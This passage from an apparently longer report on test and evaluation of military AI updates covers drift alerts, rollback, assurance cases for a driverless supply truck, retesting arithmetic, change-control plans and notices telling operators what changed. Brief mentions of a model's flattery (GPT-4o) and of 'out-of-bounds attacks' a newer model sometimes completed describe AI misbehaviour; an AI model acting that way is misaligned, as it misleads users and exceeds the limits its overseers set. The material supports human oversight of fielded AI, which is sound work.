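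Opponents also change their behaviour on purpose. Once they find a trick that works, they may save it for an important attack, so months of good audits are weak evidence of how the system will perform that day. They might also set out decoys to cause false alarms, hoping the unit will stop using its detector or go back to an older, weaker version. Because audits alone can't deal with this, testers should try each new type of decoy on the system as soon as intelligence officers learn of it, rather than wait for it to turn up in a weekly sample.

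### Alerts and who acts on them

A stricter threshold misses more real problems, while a looser one produces more false alarms, which people learn to ignore. A unit tracking 20 measures that each behave like the weekly audit should expect about three false alarms a year with limits at three standard deviations, and about 25 with limits at two. It might reasonably set the limit at two for missed ambush warnings and at three for everything else.

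The right limit also depends on how often people check. In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues set theirs at 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation and also required a large absolute change. With hourly checks on 189 endpoints, a limit of three standard deviations would probably have produced hundreds of false alarms.

When an alert arrives, testers should first rule out a fault in the measurement, such as a new auditor who grades more strictly. They can then compare the audits with the scheduled queries to look for the cause:

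| | Audited accuracy steady | Audited accuracy falling |
|---|---|---|
| Test answers unchanged | No sign of a problem | Probably drift |
| Test answers changed | Probably an unannounced update that has done little harm so far | Probably a harmful unannounced update |

This is only a first guess, because a fault that affects a few requests in a thousand may not affect any of the test queries, and will then look like drift.

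Every alert also needs a named person who will act on it. An operator should be able to stop relying on the system for a task immediately, without asking permission. The commander can then decide whether the unit keeps using it with extra checks, while the programme manager decides whether to roll it back or ask the supplier for a fix. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing tells testers to support automated systems that raise alerts or disengage the AI. Automatic disengagement makes sense for a tool that sorts reports, because analysts can sort them by hand. Disengaging a missile-defence system during an attack could be disastrous, and it may be better to leave it running with more errors.

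### When rollback works

Rollback works best when an update caused the drop in performance and the military has kept every part of the earlier version, not just the model. The military can roll back an update before anyone understands the fault. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic reversed a change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, even though it had been unable to reproduce the suspected fault in that model.

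Rollback can be slow. OpenAI took about 24 hours to return all users to the earlier GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable. The night before the rollback began, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. This kind of patch can limit the harm, but it is also a hurried update, and testers should check it as soon as they can.

Changes can also depend on one another. One of Anthropic's faults in August 2025 appeared when engineers removed a temporary fix from the previous December that they believed they no longer needed. The fix had accidentally been hiding a deeper fault. Rolling back a change may expose a problem in the same way, so testers should rerun the baseline tests afterward.

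With a hosted model, the supplier decides whether the earlier version is still available, so a military that has no copy of that version and no promise of access to it can't count on rollback. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, the software that chose between its models failed for part of a day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*. After complaints, OpenAI let paying Plus subscribers go back to GPT-4o but did not say for how long.

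Even when the old version is available, it may no longer work with the systems around it. Operators may have rewritten their agents' instructions for the new model, or a new camera may produce files that the old detector can't read. Returning to the old version may also reopen a security hole that the update closed. Disconnected units may keep running the faulty version for weeks after headquarters has gone back to the old one. If every output carries the identifier of the version that produced it, an analyst can at least see that a report from one of those units came from the faulty version.

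## Deciding how much to retest before fielding an update

Before fielding a new version, a military has to decide how much of the old version's testing to repeat. A full retest can take longer than the time until the next update. If the military skips retesting altogether, it is trusting that the new version behaves like the old one, and new versions of civilian models often behave differently from their predecessors.

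### Why old test results may not apply

With conventional equipment, testers can usually test the parts, then the assembled system, then the system in realistic use, and they seldom have to go back. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that this no longer works with machine learning, because a system may keep changing between development and fielding. If a mechanic fits a new radio to a truck, the old brake tests still count, but retraining a detector can change any of its outputs, so engineers can't test only the part that changed. According to the Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI, even retraining a model on the same data may produce a different model.

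According to the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs are hard to predict. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, adds in slides on the guidebook that input changes too small to detect can sometimes alter an output. Testers therefore have to choose which situations to test for each version.

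### An assurance case for a supply truck

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends starting with a main claim and splitting it into smaller ones until concrete evidence can support each of them. Those writing the case should also list "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false.

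Suppose an army wants to install a new detector in a driverless truck that carries supplies around a base at up to 30 km/h. The detector looks for people on the road, a second model plans the truck's path, and ordinary software applies the brakes. A soldier watches on a screen and can stop the truck. The main claim about the truck is that it fails to stop for a person in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters. The truck and its figures are invented.

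| Smaller claim | Evidence from the old version | Does the evidence survive a new detector? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't take control of the truck | Network security tests | Mostly |
| A detection reaches the brakes in time | Interface and timing tests | Yes, if the output format and processing time stay the same |
| The brakes stop the truck within 10 metres | Brake tests | Yes |
| The detector finds people | Accuracy on the independent test set | No, repeat |
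| It still finds them at night, in dust and in camouflage | Robustness tests | No, repeat |
| The soldier notices mistakes and stops the truck | Operator trials | Doubtful |
| The detector and the path planner work safely together | Driving trials | Doubtful |

Some earlier test results still hold after an update, but only under certain conditions. A new model may come with software libraries that nobody has checked for security holes. If the new model takes 0.3 seconds longer to process each picture, the truck will travel another 2.5 metres before it brakes.

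The results of the operator trials may not hold after an update, because people learn how a system tends to behave. If the old detector mostly missed people at dusk, soldiers will have learned to watch the screen closely then, and they may be looking away if the new one mostly misses people in bright sunlight. Handovers between people and software are also easy to get wrong. The guidebook on autonomous systems describes a team that was about to flight-test an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety processes, but a further hazard analysis found 50 more safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. The analysis also showed that some handovers between the human and the software were ambiguous, which an accuracy score would not have revealed.

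The results of the driving trials are in doubt because the path planner responds to the detector's output. For example, the planner might slow the truck down whenever the detector's confidence is below 0.70. If the new detector gives higher confidence scores to the same pictures, the truck will slow down less often, even though nobody has changed the planner.

When the evidence is doubtful, testers can sometimes avoid repeating the full trial with soldiers. They can first run the two detectors on the same pictures and compare where each makes mistakes and how confident it is. If the patterns are similar, a short trial with soldiers may be enough; otherwise, the testers should repeat the full trial.

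It also helps if testers record which version of each component they used for each piece of evidence, so that when a component changes they can quickly list the evidence that depended on it. The guidebook warns that assurance cases take a lot of time to maintain and that it can be hard to judge how much confidence a whole case deserves. For a summarising tool, a one-page case would probably be enough.

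### The arithmetic of rare failures

The main claim is the hardest to support again, because it concerns a rare failure. Suppose that in each trial, the truck drives towards a dummy on the road with a safety crew on board, and the crew can run 20 trials a day. If the truck fails in 0.1% of encounters, its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is 0.999ⁿ. The testers want that chance to be below 5%, so that a truck this unreliable would probably not pass:

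0.999ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994

About 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Dividing three by the failure rate gives a quick estimate of the number of trials needed.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed without a failure | Days at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 59 | 3 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 15 |
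| Under 0.5% | 598 | 30 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 |
| Under 0.01% | 29,956 | about 1,500 |

The Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models would leave time for 600 trials, which support a claim a fifth as strong as the one the army wants. If a new version came out every 30 days, the crew would finish all the trials the army's claim requires for one version just as its fifth successor arrived.

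Testing could take longer than 150 days. If the truck fails once, the testers need about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim. If engineers fix the fault, they have made a new version and, strictly speaking, the count starts again. A good truck can also fail the test by bad luck. One that fails in 0.05% of encounters is twice as reliable as the army requires, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure.

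The trials also have to resemble real use. If the crew runs all 3,000 on dry roads in daylight, the testers learn nothing about fog. If the crew divides them equally among ten conditions, the 300 trials in each support a claim of under 1% for that condition.

### Ways to shorten the trials

Simulation is the most obvious way to save time, since a computer could run 3,000 encounters overnight. The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends starting mostly in simulation and gradually adding real equipment and people. But the simulator has to include whatever would make the real truck fail. If its designers left out frost on the camera lens, no number of simulated runs will reveal a failure caused by frost. Testers can check the simulator by recreating some of the live trials in it and comparing the results. They need to repeat this check after an update, because the new detector may react to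 small differences between real and simulated pictures that didn't affect the old one.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools. Programmes could then share the cost of checking them. CNAS also wants test safety rules to account for the different risk to human lives when a system has no crew. If such rules allowed 60 uncrewed trials a day, 3,000 trials would take 50 days instead of 150.

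Testers can also count each of the old version's trials as a fraction of a trial of the new version. Suppose the old version passed 3,000 trials and the testers count each as 0.8 of a new trial. That gives them the equivalent of 2,400 trials, so they need 600 more, which takes 30 days. If they count each old trial as half, they need 1,500 more, which takes 75 days. This method assumes that the new version behaves much like the old one, and no formula can establish whether 0.8 is right. Newer versions of civilian models get many questions wrong that earlier versions answered correctly, so 0.8 could be far too high.

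Replaying the recordings from the old trials to the new detector would be safer. If it finds the same people at the same moments in all 3,000 recordings, the old trials are good evidence about the new detector too. Replay works less well if the new detector would have changed what the truck did, because a truck that braked earlier would have recorded different pictures from that point on. The testers also need access to the recordings. Seif and colleagues point out that contractors, developmental testers and operational testers belong to different organisations with different aims, which makes it hard to combine their evidence.

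The army can also limit the harm when the detector fails, an approach known as runtime assurance. For example, a simple radar could stop the truck whenever something solid is too close, whatever the detector reports. If the detector fails in fewer than 1% of encounters and the radar misses fewer than 10% of those cases, the truck fails to stop in fewer than 0.1% of encounters. To support these claims without seeing a failure, the testers would need 299 trials of the detector and 29 of the radar with the detector switched off. The crew could finish both sets in 17 days, but the testers could then be only about 90% confident in the combined claim, because either result might be due to luck.

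The multiplication assumes that the radar works as well when the detector fails as it does at other times. A person lying flat on the road may be hard for both to find, and mud may cover both sensors at once. The army also has to assume that stopping is safe, which may not be true on a road under fire.

The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends a related method, code isolation, which separates critical software from the rest. Testers can then approve most noncritical changes without extensive testing. With this method, the army could change the truck's map display every week, but the detector is critical and would still need full testing. Code isolation costs more at the start, and its full benefits require a modular design.

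### A graded procedure

Since full trials take so long, testers should match the amount of testing to the change and to the harm a failure could cause. The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), a manual for software in general, calls for levels of testing based on risk. It also describes control gates, points at which someone decides whether the software can move to the next stage. The following procedure applies the same idea to AI updates.

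Testers first classify the update by what changed and what the system does. They shouldn't rely on the supplier's version number, as the losses from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 showed.

| Change | Chatbot that fills in travel forms | Driverless supply truck |
|---|---|---|
| One setting or document | Automated tests | Automated tests, affected slices and a day of driving |
| Retraining on additional data | Automated tests and affected slices | Every step |
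| New model from the supplier | Automated tests, affected slices and use in a few offices first | Every step, with as many live trials as time allows |

Testers then run automated regression tests, which check whether the new version can still do the tasks the old one did adequately. They give both versions the same protected test set, compare the results item by item and apply the pass marks they set in advance. This may take only a few hours. The software manual assigns regression testing to the developer, with support from the testers. For AI, the testers should also run these tests themselves, because developers must not see the independent test set.

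If the new version passes, testers add more items from the slices that the change is most likely to affect. For example, if engineers retrained the truck's detector to recognise people in white winter clothing, testers would collect more pictures of snow. They should also test a few randomly chosen slices, because retraining can make the detector worse at something that seems unrelated, such as recognising people on bicycles.

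The next step is a trial with soldiers who already use the old version. It should include situations where the new detector is known to fail, so that testers can see whether the soldiers notice the failures. The manual on operational testing of AI lists users' ability to recognise and react to unexpected behaviour among the things to evaluate. The trial should also be realistically stressful. Kreps (2025) points out in *AI on the Frontline* that exercises may overstate a tool's readiness if they lack the stress and unpredictability of facing an opponent.

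The army then installs the update in a few units. Suppose it has 100 trucks that each meet people on the road 40 times a day. Five trucks with the new detector would have 200 encounters a day, or 3,000 in 15 days, which is ten times as fast as the crewed trials. But these encounters involve real people instead of dummies, so the five trucks need extra safeguards, such as a lower speed and a soldier on board who can brake. The testers would count each time the soldier had to brake as a failure. If the new detector failed in 1% of encounters, they would have about an 87% chance of seeing at least one failure on the first day. The other 95 trucks keep the old detector, so if failures rise in both groups, the weather is a more likely cause than the update.

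Having two versions in use brings its own risk. Kreps describes an imaginary exercise in which two allied teams receive the same intelligence but have different default settings, so one fires on the system's recommendation while the other waits for a person to review it. Two units with different versions could also respond differently, so it would be better to update units that work closely together at the same time.

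Before the limited fielding starts, the programme manager should write down which results will lead the army to extend the update to more trucks and which will lead it to withdraw the update. For example, the army might extend the update to 25 trucks after 3,000 encounters without a failure, and return all five trucks to the old detector after any failure. Someone should have to approve the extension, or the update may spread because nobody objected.

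If the test material is ready in advance, the automated tests might take one day, the slices four and the operator trial five. That leaves 20 days of a 30-day cycle for limited fielding, which is enough for 3,000 encounters. The army could then judge the update from as many encounters as 150 days of crewed trials would provide, but the truck would meet real people after only ten days of testing. That seems acceptable for a slow truck with a soldier on board, but it would not be for a system that selects targets.

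Sometimes a commander can't wait even ten days, for example when an update closes a security hole that an opponent is already using. Testers should run the skipped tests after the update is fielded, and the commander should keep extra limits on the system until those tests are finished.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical regulators have faced a similar problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a manufacturer to get new permission before making a significant change to a medical device, which makes frequent retraining impractical. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long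 as it follows the approved plan. For example, a company whose software finds bleeding in brain scans might get permission to retrain it for new types of scanner, provided the software still finds at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed test.

A similar plan would suit the truck's detector. It might let the programme retrain the detector on new pictures of people but not replace the camera or raise the speed limit. The new version would have to pass the automated tests, process each picture as quickly as before and complete 600 live trials without a failure. Any other change would go back to the testers for a full decision. People could then argue about the pass marks before anyone was waiting for an update.

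The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI already requires the programme manager to set criteria that will trigger new testing after fielding. It also requires test plans to state when, how and how often models are trained and which regression tests will follow. These rules fix in advance when testing will happen but, unlike an FDA plan, not which results will be good enough.

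General-purpose models fit the FDA's scheme badly. A device manufacturer can describe the changes it plans to make, but a military usually doesn't know what Google will change in the next Gemini. A medical device also has a defined intended use, whereas people build custom agents on GenAI.mil for whatever jobs they choose. New models can also have abilities that nobody thought to test for when writing the plan. For example, a plan based on GPT-5.5 might not have included a test for the out-of-bounds attacks that GPT-6 Astra sometimes completed.

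A military could deal with some of these problems by writing each plan around a task instead of a change. For instance, a plan might allow any new model to summarise patrol reports if it keeps at least 98% of the warnings about sources, adds no facts of its own and passes a current set of conduct tests. Such a plan could cover a model from another supplier, which might have helped offices that had to replace Claude. But somebody would have to build a test set for every task, so the plans would probably cover only a few important tasks, and most custom agents would still change without any test.

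### The argument over speed

Supporters of fast updates can point to Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors for commanders. Kreps describes how it began as a NATO-sponsored programme backed by Ukraine's defence ministry. During the war, developers changed the system while units were fighting with it, adding features such as automated target recognition. Kreps says updates arrived in days rather than months, but doesn't cite a source for that pace or give figures on how well the updates worked. The example therefore suggests that an army can update a system this quickly, but it doesn't show how many of the updates made the system worse.

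An invented example illustrates the case for fielding an update quickly. Suppose 100 enemy drones arrive each day and the current detection system misses 10. A new version will probably miss only 6, but there is a 10% chance that it is faulty and will miss 20. A two-day test would show whether it is faulty.

| Choice | Drones missed in 30 days, on average |
|---|---|
| Keep the old version for 30 days while testing | 300 |
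| Field the new version at once, and never notice if it is faulty | 222 |
| Test for two days, then field the new version unless it is faulty | 199 |
| Field the new version at once, and go back after three days if it is faulty | 195 |

The 30-day test is by far the worst choice. A two-day test does much better, and with these numbers testing is worth the delay if it takes no more than about eight days. If the unit would notice a faulty version within three days anyway, skipping the test works slightly better. This may be why rapid updating makes sense for a system like Delta, whose users are in combat and presumably notice quickly when a drone gets through. It makes less sense for a tool that summarises reports, because its users may never notice that it has started leaving out warnings.

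The right choice also depends on how likely the new version is to be faulty. If the chance were 2% instead of 10%, testing would be worth the delay only if it took less than two days. In October 2023, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, warned that the armed services might field AI before testers could define and carry out adequate tests of its capabilities and limitations. If that happens, commanders have no good way to know whether the chance of a fault is 2% or 40%.

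Average losses are also a poor guide when a single mistake could be catastrophic. Kreps cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 civilians. Investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis system had performed as designed, but that its operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. Kreps blames this partly on too little training for difficult conditions, and worries that shorter deployment cycles will leave even less time to train. The case shows why testing the accuracy of a weapon's software alone isn't enough, though it isn't evidence that fast updates cause such disasters, since the Vincennes wasn't using a newly updated AI model.

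Kreps wants militaries to keep adopting AI quickly but standardise how operators act on its outputs, record the model version behind every recommendation, and compare how different units respond to identical inputs. She argues that these measures wouldn't slow adoption. She is probably right about recording versions, which software can do automatically, but her claim is less convincing for comparing units in joint exercises, which take time to organise.

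### Guidance since 2023

In late 2023, the Pentagon's researchers still had to work out how to handle retesting. At a research review on 15 November, SERC (2023), a university research centre that works for the Pentagon, presented a plan for research on testing AI that ran to 2026 and beyond. Under model updates, the plan listed ways to measure drift, criteria for triggering new tests, model recalibration and regression testing.

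The department has since turned some of these topics into requirements. The two manuals of December 2024 cover regression testing, and the one on AI also requires criteria for new tests and a plan for monitoring changes that may make them necessary. The two guidebooks of 2025 are advisory. The one on autonomous systems recommends regular testing after the military accepts a system, including by red teams, whose job is to make the system fail. It also recommends that officials document, before deployment, how much risk they will tolerate and what range of behaviour is acceptable.

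Large gaps remain. The manual on operational testing of AI excludes generative AI, so its requirements don't cover the chatbots that change most often. The software manual has no such exclusion and presumably covers chatbots that the department buys through its normal acquisition system, but it deals with software in general. The AI manual also lets each programme choose its own criteria for new tests. It would seem to allow a criterion as vague as "any significant change", in which case people would have to argue about what counts as significant when an update arrived.

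## Helping operators understand what has changed

Even if a new version passes its tests, its users still have habits they formed with the old one. For example, an analyst may have stopped rereading the translated reports that version 4 of the report-sorting tool marked as routine. With version 5, which gets more translations wrong, that habit will leave some warnings unread.

### When a more accurate model makes a team worse

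*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital. The model is right 95% of the time, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a model that is right 98% of the time but, unknown to the doctor, makes errors on elderly patients.

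The researchers tested this idea with a game in which workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website decided which objects on an imaginary assembly line were defective. An AI assistant named Marvin recommended an answer for each object. The worker could accept it or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. The researchers assigned the defects at random, so nobody could learn to spot them. But workers saw the result after every object, so they could learn when Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

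At first Marvin was right 80% of the time. Workers who always accepted its advice would earn nothing on average, because 0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0. Workers could make money only by learning when Marvin was likely to be wrong. After 75 of the 150 objects, Bansal and colleagues changed Marvin to a version that was right 85% of the time. For some workers, the new version was wrong only on objects that the old one also got wrong, such as small blue squares. These workers scored higher than they would have without an update. For others, the new version was also wrong on objects that the old one had got right, and they scored lower than they would have with the old, less accurate version.

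The payoffs partly explain why the update did not help. A worker who knew exactly when Marvin failed could earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of 15 cents over the last 75 objects. Accepting a single new error cost 16 cents, more than the entire gain. The same update might have helped if the penalty for mistakes had been smaller.

The result therefore applies best to work where accepting an error is far worse than having to check, such as looking for ambush warnings. Analysts can also judge a report for themselves, so they would catch some errors that these workers couldn't. However, the workers got feedback after every object, and their performance recovered as they learned the new pattern. An analyst may wait months for feedback and could keep the wrong habit for much longer.

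An update does the most harm when it adds errors in cases where people trust the system. New errors matter less in reports that analysts always reread. Before writing a notice about an update, testers should therefore ask analysts which outputs they no longer check.

Bansal and colleagues also retrained models for three high-stakes tasks, and describe this work more fully in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). After ordinary retraining, the new models did not reliably get right what the old ones had got right. In the worst case, a new model for predicting deaths in hospital kept only 40% of the old model's correct answers. But the old model was trained on 200 examples and the new one on 5,000, so most real updates would probably lose less.

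### Whether people notice an update

In *What Lies Beneath?* (2023; final version 2025), Mohanty, Lim and Luther tested whether 252 people recruited online would notice when a system changed. Each participant did eight searches for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. For each search, the website randomly used one of two Microsoft face-recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021. Participants then judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

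Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.87% of the time, which is about as good as guessing. They said it had changed 57% of the time when it had and 62% of the time when it hadn't. Yet the two models behaved very differently, since the older one returned 378 possible matches on average and the newer one returned 20.

The newer model helped participants only a little. They found 62.6% of the correct matches in its results, compared with 56.1% for the older model, and picked false matches about as often with both models. But these figures understate the newer model's advantage because they leave out matches that a model never displayed.

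Mohanty and colleagues then studied ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such portraits. They told the users that a new model was available, without saying how it differed, and let them switch between it and the old one for two weeks. The users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. They also developed conflicting theories about how the models worked. For example, one user decided that the new model was reading words tagged on the photographs. Two users thought the old model was slower, although the two models took the same time.

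So a military can't count on operators to notice an unannounced update, and an operator's feeling that a tool has changed is weak evidence that it has. People who use a tool every day might notice changes better than people who tried it eight times. But the regular users' theories suggest that labeling a model "new" doesn't teach even experienced people when to trust it.

### Showing people the difference

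Examples can help operators understand what an update has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) describes an experiment in which 280 online participants corrected a simulated agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, the researchers produced an updated agent. They warned participants that updates could make it worse.

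One group saw the old and new agents side by side on the board they had just corrected. Another group saw them on the board where the agents' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse overall, the group that saw the largest differences chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The group that saw the board they had just corrected did so 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance.

But both groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw. Participants even rated the familiar board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. So asking operators whether they liked a notice is a poor way to find out whether it worked.

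Another group received only a text notice of each update. Solomon and colleagues didn't let this group reject updates, so the experiment can't show how well people judge an update from the notice alone. Striking examples can also mislead. A unit that sees only the three worst failures of a generally better version may refuse the update, so testers should say how common each failure is.

None of these experiments recruited military personnel. The participants were online workers and, in the two-week study, people who identify old photographs. Soldiers have more training and more at stake, so the percentages may not apply to them.

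### Confidence and justified reliance

In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), C. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which depends on the properties of the system. Reliance differs from both because it is what people do with the system's advice.

*Adjust for Trust* describes a way to measure both trust and reliance. In the experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. After learning which answers were correct, the person rates their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Testers could use the same steps with the sorting tool. Suppose three analysts each grade 20 practice reports, and the tool is right about ten of them:

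| | Analyst A | Analyst B | Analyst C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (0 to 10) | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong grades accepted, out of 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Right grades rejected, out of 10 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Analyst A relies on the tool too much and Analyst C relies on it too little. A briefing that praised version 5 might raise everybody's trust rating while making them all behave more like Analyst A.

Reliance is justified when there is good evidence that this version does this task well enough, given how serious an error would be and how much effort checking takes. An analyst might reasonably rely on version 5 for most reports but not for translations, a difference that a single trust rating can't show.

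Pfaff also repeats an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Pfaff gives no measurements, but the earlier example of analysts who checked a more confident model less shows how a better model could make a team perform worse.

### What commanders need to know

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises commanders to consider a decision-support system's scope, its data and how people work with it, and to decide when, where and in what context units may use it. An update can make any of those decisions out of date. For example, a commander who allowed units to grade translations with version 4 should decide again for version 5.

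Explaining updates to operators matters more when fewer people are doing the work. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven in 2022 did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. If an update introduces a new kind of error, far fewer people are there to notice it. The paper recommends that the Pentagon fund data and evaluation teams at its combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations. Those teams would be well placed to write notices telling operators what has changed, since they would know the test results and the operators' work.

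Pfaff argues that reliability is too narrow a standard for systems that predict an enemy's intentions or propose plans. People can check whether a detector has found a tank, but nobody can know in advance whether a plan will work, and a plan that fails may still have been the best one available. He wants commanders to ask how well the people, software and data together fit the situation. That fit depends on whether the system presents relevant information clearly, produces plausible explanations and improves with feedback. Commanders and staff would reassess the fit in every decision cycle.

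A notice that describes how a tool's behaviour has changed could be useful for planning tools, because testers can't say that a tool's plans are right 68 times out of 100. For example, the new version might suggest two courses of action where the old one suggested four, or mention fuel less often.

But claiming that a system fits is easier than measuring whether it does, and a version that writes more persuasively may seem more plausible without fitting any better. In his monograph *Fighting with Data* (2026), Pfaff himself warns that people who judge outputs by their own experience may reinforce their biases. People can check the sorting tool's grades, so its measured reliability should come first.

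### A change notice for the sorting tool

In the earlier comparison, version 5 missed 12 urgent reports that version 4 had caught, and caught four that version 4 had missed. Suppose nine of those 12 were translations, but only one of the four was. The whole net increase of eight missed urgent reports then comes from translations. A one-page notice might look like this:

| Report-sorting tool | Version 5 replaces version 4 on Monday |
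|---|---|
| What to do differently | Read every machine-translated report yourself, even if the tool marks it as routine. |
| What got worse | Translated reports. In our tests, version 4 graded 80 out of 100 correctly. Version 5 graded 68 correctly and missed nine urgent ones that version 4 had caught. |
| Example | "They will close the bridge road after dark." Version 4 marked this as urgent, which was correct. Version 5 marked it as routine. |
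| What improved | Other reports. Version 5 graded about 90 out of 100 correctly, up from 86. It raises fewer false alarms but misses as many urgent reports as before. |
| What changed | The supplier replaced the model. The screen and the grades look the same. |
| How sure we are | Version 5 is very probably worse at translations. The drop could be as small as 4 in 100 or as large as 20. We tested few urgent reports, so those figures are rough. |
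| How to report an error | Press "Wrong grade" and give a reason, or call the duty tester. You may stop using the tool for any task at any time. |
| Your version | See the top right of your screen. If it shows 4, keep working as before. |

The instruction comes first because some people will read only one line. The notice leaves out the rise in overall accuracy from 85% to 88% because knowing this might encourage analysts to check less of everything.

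A good notice can also change whether an update is worth installing. Version 5 looked harmful earlier because it missed more urgent reports. But if analysts read every translation themselves, the tool's grades matter only for the other 900 reports. On those, version 5 misses no more urgent reports than version 4 and raises 42 fewer false alarms. A unit that receives 20 translations a day and spends three minutes reading each would need an hour a day. If analysts ignore the notice, the unit will still miss the extra urgent reports.

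### Model cards and release notes

Model cards and suppliers' release notes serve other purposes:

| | Change notice | Model card | Supplier's release notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual author | The military's testers | The model's developer | The supplier |
| Content | How two versions differ on the unit's own work | One model's intended uses, measured performance and limits | New features and fixes, for all customers |
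| Main use | Telling operators what to do differently | Judging whether a model might suit a task | Learning that something has changed |

Model cards are a poor substitute for change notices. Developers often fail to revise their documentation after an update, according to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025). Even a card that compares versions may be too general to help with a particular decision. Hatherley discusses "update cards", which would list changes in a model's performance, training data, limits and biases.

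Hatherley doubts that these would solve what he calls update opacity, which occurs when even experts can't tell why a new version answers the same question differently. The notice for the sorting tool doesn't solve it either, because it doesn't explain why version 5 gets more translations wrong. But analysts can follow its instruction without knowing the reason.

Release notes have a different weakness. The supplier writing them seldom knows how each customer uses the model. Mohanty and colleagues say that large providers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, often release face-recognition updates without detailing how they affect customers' tasks. Microsoft described its 2021 model as its most accurate, but the researchers had to test it themselves to find out how well it handled Civil War portraits.

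### A performance history by version

A change notice covers one update, but people also need a record of earlier ones. This invented history uses the same 1,000 test reports for every version:

| Version | In use | Translations right | Other reports right | Urgent reports missed | Instruction to analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | January to June | 71% | 84% | 30 | Read all translations |
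| 4 | July to February | 80% | 86% | 20 | None |
| 5 | Since March | 68% | 90% | 28 | Read all translations |

Operators mainly need to know the current version's weaknesses and instructions. The older rows help when an analyst goes back to an old report. If version 3 marked a translated report as routine, the analyst should read it again. The older rows also show that anyone who joined the unit while it used version 4 never had to read every translation, and may need more practice than longer-serving colleagues.

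A commander needs the trend in serious errors and a list of which units have which version. The rise from 20 missed urgent reports to 28 should prompt the commander to ask whether analysts are following the instruction. Testers need the full record, including every output, the test set's version and the uncertainty in each figure. Giving operators all of that would probably make the information they need hard to find.

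### How notices fail

Many people won't read notices if they receive too many. A soldier who uses six tools, each updated every two weeks, would get 156 notices a year. Hatherley warns that update information can overload people, and that writing it may be impractical if a system changes every other day. A sensible approach would be to send a notice only when operators need to do something differently, and to record all other updates in the history. Operators should still be able to see the version number on the screen.

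Warnings inside the tool can also lose their effect. If the tool put a warning on every report, 88% of the warnings would appear beside a correct grade, and analysts would soon ignore them. If it warned only about translations, about one warning in three would appear beside a wrong grade.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because the notice would show an opponent which messages are more likely to escape attention. The unit could put only the instruction in an ordinary notice and keep the test results on a secure network. But people may distrust instructions given without reasons. Hatherley gives the example of the early COVID-19 pandemic, when guidance on protective equipment kept changing without clear reasons, which left doctors confused and distrustful. An officer could explain the reason at a secure briefing, but allied units without access would not hear it.

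Units may also have different versions of the same system. Hatherley imagines a doctor who works at two hospitals that have updated the same diagnostic system separately, so that it gives different diagnoses for patients with identical symptoms. Similarly, an analyst who moves from a brigade with version 4 to a headquarters with version 5 may bring habits that are wrong for version 5. The headquarters should give new arrivals its current notice.

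The same version can also look different to different users. Systems like Maven let users build their own displays and workflows, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. If an analyst's display hides all reports marked as routine, the analyst can't follow an instruction to read every translation until somebody changes the display.

### When operators need retraining

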